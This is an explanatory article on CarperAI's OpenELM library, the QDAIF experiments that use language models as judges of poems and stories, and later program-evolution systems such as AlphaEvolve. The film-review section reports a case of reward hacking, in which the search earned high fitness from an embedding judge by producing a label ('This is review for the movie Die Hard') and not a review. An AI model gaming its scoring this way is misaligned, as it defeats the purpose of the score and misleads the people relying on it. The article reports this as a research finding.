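CarperAI said that version 0.2.1 lacked only the reinforcement-learning stage, but the same description lists only MAP-Elites on a few environments, mutation by prompting, and the optional sandbox as things users could run. It mentions no dataset of evolved robots and no model trained on one. The most cautious reading is that OpenELM reproduced the method for generating robots, had some code for the training that follows, and never reached the reinforcement-learning stage.

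No published OpenELM run matches the paper's Sodarace results. CarperAI tested its diff models on repairing bugs, not on evolving robots, and left a closer look at their value for mutation to future work. The nearest thing to a replication is the robot experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, who used OpenELM's simulator to study LMX. It has the same three features and also scores robots by distance, but otherwise it differs a great deal:

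| | Lehman and colleagues | Meyerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variation operator | Diff model, 300M parameters | LMX with CodeGen models of 350M, 2B and 6B |
| Further training on accepted edits | Yes | No |
| Starting programs | One per run, from a set of four | Seven together |
| Candidates per run | 1,024,000 | 10,000 |

Each run was therefore about a hundredth of the original length. To save computing time, Meyerson and colleagues also measured the distance after only one second of simulated time, so the QD scores of the two experiments can't be compared. The starting programs also made the task easier, because three of the seven (the wheel, the runner and the galloper) were robots that ELM had already evolved. The other four were the original seeds.

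The experiment shows that OpenELM's simulator and a MAP-Elites search work together, and the largest model produced fitter and more diverse robots than the smaller ones. But success depended heavily on the prompt. Changing the order of the parent programs sometimes changed the share of valid robots by more than 50%. The prompt also had to end with the first line of the new function. Without that line, prompts with one parent program produced no valid robots, and with two or three parents the share of valid robots fell by 15%. A diff model avoids this problem because it edits an existing function, but nobody published a Sodarace run with CarperAI's diff models.

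Computing time probably has something to do with that. With the 6B model, 10,000 candidates took up to 30 hours on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres. At that speed, a single run of the original length would take about four months, and the paper had twelve. Meyerson and colleagues expected faster software to cut the time by up to a factor of ten, and the smaller models were already much faster. CarperAI therefore probably had enough computing power for a full-length run with the 350M diff model, which is close in size to the one in the paper.

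## Language models as judges, and other research done with OpenELM

To search for poems, MAP-Elites needs numbers for traits such as a poem's quality and the gloominess of its tone. A simulator can measure how far a robot travels, but no formula measures these traits. Bradley and colleagues get the numbers by asking a language model about each text. They call the method Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF), and they built their experiments on OpenELM. A language model also writes the new texts, usually by LMX.

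### From an answer to a score

In one experiment, the judge reads a text and answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it is a high-quality story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician. A plain yes or no is of little use to a search, since most candidates would tie. But a language model calculates a probability for every word it might output next, and the fitness score uses the probabilities of the two answers:

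$$\text{fitness} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 15%, with the rest spread over other words, the fitness is 0.8. A slightly better story might score 0.83, so the search can improve a text gradually.

The text's position on the grid comes from the same calculation with a different pair of answers. For opinions about eating vegetables, the judge chooses between "positive" and "negative". If the probabilities of these answers are 2% and 78%, the text's position is 0.025 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

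Bradley and colleagues divided this scale into 20 niches of unequal width. Seven lie between 0 and 0.05, seven between 0.95 and 1, and only two between 0.2 and 0.8. They used unequal widths because the model's probabilities don't change evenly with the text. A reader may notice a difference between opinions scored 0.01 and 0.04, but evenly spaced niches would put them together.

In a test on opinions, unevenly spaced niches gave a higher QD score, and evenly spaced ones left the middle of the scale empty. For stories sorted from horror to romance, the evenly spaced niches scored higher. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the two grids reward different sets of texts, but a user can't assume that one spacing suits every feature.

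### The film-review experiment

Bradley and colleagues first described QDAIF in May 2023, in a blog post by CarperAI and a longer version by the AI company Aleph Alpha, whose Luminous models they used. One task was to evolve reviews of the action film *Die Hard*. The grid's 400 niches sorted reviews by how positive they were and how much they dealt with the film's characters.

Over five runs, QDAIF reached an average QD score of 135.98 (standard error 7.06), while the baseline reached 41.97 (standard error 0.92). The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but QDAIF was likely to score higher because the QD score rewards coverage of the grid, and only QDAIF was designed to cover it.

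The fitness score in this experiment came from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, rather than from a yes-or-no question. The model compared each review with the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'", and a closer match meant higher fitness. After 500 iterations, one of the highest-scoring reviews on the positive side read, "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

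This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The reference phrase is a label for a review rather than a review, so the scoring rewarded the search for producing more labels. The later paper compared this kind of scoring with asking a language model directly, in searches for opinions about vegetables. People preferred the texts found by asking directly in all four versions of the search they looked at. In the standard version, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.2 out of 5, though each average covers only five texts.

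### Opinions, stories and poems

The full paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Its main experiments evolved opinions about vegetables and short stories about the spy and the politician. The stories had three separate grids: one from horror to romance, one from tragic to happy endings, and one that combined the two features. Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four baselines, all starting from the same three hand-written examples:

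- a fixed prompt containing the examples, used again and again;
- the same prompt with the examples in a random order each time;
- a random search, which adds every new text to the pool of possible examples;
- LMX for quality only, which keeps the 100 texts with the highest fitness.

Each method ran for 2,000 iterations with five random seeds, although the paper's list of settings gives 5,000 iterations for the combined grid. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than every baseline in all four comparisons. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, from 2023, excluded one creative writing domain from this claim. Searching for quality alone did no better overall than repeating a fixed prompt.

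A stronger competing method rewarded novelty and rejected texts with a fitness below 0.8. On the combined story grid, its results eventually came within QDAIF's range, but they took longer to get there and varied more.

Bradley and colleagues also trained the writing model on the best texts found so far in a run. A similar step had helped ELM in Sodarace, but here one round of training made little difference and repeated rounds made the results worse. The best version with repeated training averaged 78.7 out of 100 on the combined grid, compared with 84.1 without training. They suspected the model was learning to repeat its old texts.

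In the poetry experiment, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. The grid had five genres, including haiku and hymn, and five tones. GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. In each iteration, GPT-4 rewrote an existing poem in a different genre and tone. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130. Asking for 200 unrelated poems scored 76, and rewriting the same starting poem every time scored 99.

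However, the unrelated poems came from a prompt that mentioned no genre or tone. When Bradley and colleagues instead named a randomly chosen genre and tone in the prompt, without any evolution, the poems filled the whole grid. QDAIF matched that result only when its prompts also named them. With an older version of GPT-4, QDAIF did better than the direct requests. If a user can list the niches in advance and the model can write for each, asking directly may be enough. Evolution still has the advantage that the new poems carry over images from a poem the user supplied.

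### What a high QD score is worth

QDAIF chose its texts with the same judge that later calculated the QD score. A high score therefore shows that the search filled many niches with texts this judge rates highly, but not necessarily that the writing is good and varied. If the writer and the judge are similar models, they may also share blind spots. A Luminous model with 13 billion parameters wrote the opinions and stories, and a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them. The same model wrote and judged the poems, though QDAIF still did better than the unrelated poems and the repeated rewriting when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the writing.

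To check the judge, six people rated sets of five texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, gave it 1 to 5 points for quality and put it in one of three categories, such as horror, romance or neither. From this Bradley and colleagues calculated a human QD score, which is highest, at 1, when a set contains top-rated texts in all three categories:

| Method | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average |
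|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 |
| Random search | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.606 |
| LMX, quality only | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 |

QDAIF and the fixed prompt are practically tied. QDAIF did better on both kinds of story but much worse on opinions, and the fixed prompt had the higher average quality rating, 4.13 against 3.90. Each figure for a single task comes from five texts from one run, so even the large differences could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The raters were also co-authors and colleagues, although they rated the texts blind.

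The human score is also rather coarse for this purpose. It has three categories, while the grid had 20 niches, and the three opinions in the fixed prompt were already positive, negative and neutral. Filling the niches in between does not raise a method's human score.

The study's evidence for the judge's sorting is stronger. The model and a human rater agreed on the category 73% of the time, the same rate as between two human raters. When the two human raters agreed, the model chose the same category 82% of the time.

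The model was less reliable at judging quality. Human ratings generally rose with the model's score, but the two were unrelated among texts that scored above 0.995, the range a successful search reaches. The QD score also failed to reflect some differences in human ratings. Starting without hand-written examples made no clear difference to the QD score, but cut the average human QD score from 0.772 to 0.383. For the horror and romance stories, the average human rating rose from 3.43 when a model with 13 billion parameters wrote them to 4.03 with 70 billion, but the largest model had the lowest QD score of the three sizes tried.

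Some of this comes from the wording of the prompt rather than a flaw in the judge. For opinions, the judge was asked only whether the text was about eating vegetables, so 0.99 was a reasonable score for an opinion that made the same point about restaurants three times in nearly the same words. But for stories, the judge was asked about flow, plot and repetition.

The human study didn't include the poems, so there are no reader ratings to check the case where one model both wrote and judged. The closest thing to an outside check is a small programming experiment, also with GPT-4 in both roles. The task was to write a sorting function without Python's built-in sorting commands, and QDAIF's judge classified the programs by readability and efficiency. QDAIF's QD score was only slightly higher than that of repeated requests, 47 against 43 out of 90. But 53 of its 100 programs used something other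 than bubble sort, the simplest textbook method, compared with 5 from repeated requests. About the same number passed the tests, 77 from QDAIF and 78 from repeated requests.

Anyone can check that variety without relying on GPT-4's opinion, by looking at which algorithm each program uses. The grid may not have caused it, though. QDAIF's prompt showed the model an existing program and asked for a different approach, while the repeated request included no earlier program. Asking for a different approach each time, without MAP-Elites, might have worked as well.

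### Who has used OpenELM's code

Few researchers have reported using OpenELM in published work. Besides QDAIF, there is the robot experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, and Lehman co-wrote both papers. Aleph Alpha brought in researchers and models from outside CarperAI, but it was a partner in QDAIF, and some of its staff contributed to the library. No independent group is known to have published results from the code, though some researchers may have used it without naming it.

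Even the QDAIF work is only partly in the main version of the library. CarperAI included the poetry task but left the code for the experiments that used LMX in an experimental branch.

Citations are easier to find, but they don't imply use. For example, the survey *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model* (2024) cites the book chapter about OpenELM. *TurboEvolve* (2026) cites the ELM paper, but its system runs on OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation inspired by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve has no direct connection with OpenELM.

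### Later systems that evolve programs

AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, a user supplies a rough program and code that scores it. The loop is then the same as ELM's, but much else is different:

| | ELM in Sodarace | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One diff model, 300M parameters | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro together |
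| What the model reads | One program and a short commit message | Several earlier programs with their scores, instructions and background |
| Size of a search | About a million candidates | Thousands of model outputs |
| Training during the project | On edits that the search accepted | None |
| Aim | Many different robots | The best score on one or more measures |

AlphaEvolve normally writes diffs too, but in a format without line numbers. The model copies the passage to be replaced and then writes the new version. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade properties that are hard to program, such as simplicity, and add the grades to the other scores. This resembles QDAIF's use of a judge, except that AlphaEvolve still relies on running the code.

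With this system, Novikov and colleagues found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. They also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. OpenELM has no result comparable to either of these.

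Other developers soon built similar open-source systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which runs several populations side by side and combines ideas from different programs. Researchers now build on OpenEvolve, as CarperAI had hoped they would build on OpenELM. *TurboEvolve* modifies it to request several different programs in one response, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses it for a problem about matrices of zeros and ones.

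ELM gets little credit in writing about these systems. Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve as an extension of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that evolved single functions. They briefly mention related work on simulated robots, which may be ELM. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) traces the idea to its own research in 2023. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, credit FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with establishing the approach, although the ELM paper came out before either. It is hard to tell how much ELM influenced the later systems.

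### Evolution against repeated sampling

If a model can already write good programs, a user might do as well by asking it many times and keeping the best answer as with evolutionary search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two methods. Independent sampling sends the same prompt repeatedly. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran without errors into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds. The programs' scores don't affect which ones are selected, so the method is roughly LMX without selection by fitness.

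| Task | Limit | Result of the simple methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 of model use each | Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4, sequential on 6 |
| Ten programming contest problems | 50 programs each | Both beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, on 2, sequential on 6 |
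| Designing a system of model calls to solve maths questions | About 50 to 90 designs tested | Independent sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve |

Sequential sampling even matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a smaller budget. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so the score on any single problem means little, but the agreement across different tasks and limits is much stronger evidence.

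They also found that the definition of the problem mattered more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Rewriting the problem to cover more functions let every method reach 0.3482. In OpenELM, the user makes that kind of decision when writing the Environment.

This seems to conflict with *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which had reported that choosing parents partly by their scores worked better than choosing them at random. But that experiment changed only one part of the ShinkaEvolve system, whereas Gideoni and colleagues compared whole systems on equal budgets. Selection can improve a complicated system without making it better than a simple one on the same budget.

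The comparison is also weaker evidence against ELM than against AlphaEvolve's successors. It measures the best single result, and three of its four tasks involve kinds of program that current models can readily write. ELM was meant for finding many different programs, of kinds that a model can't write on request. Nobody has run an equally careful test of ELM for that purpose.

Other evidence suggests that the search itself contributes less than the final scores imply. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and found that about 30% of the lines added to programs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numerical settings, using a conventional optimiser and 24 evaluations. The adjusted program matched or beat the best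 program of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases they compared.
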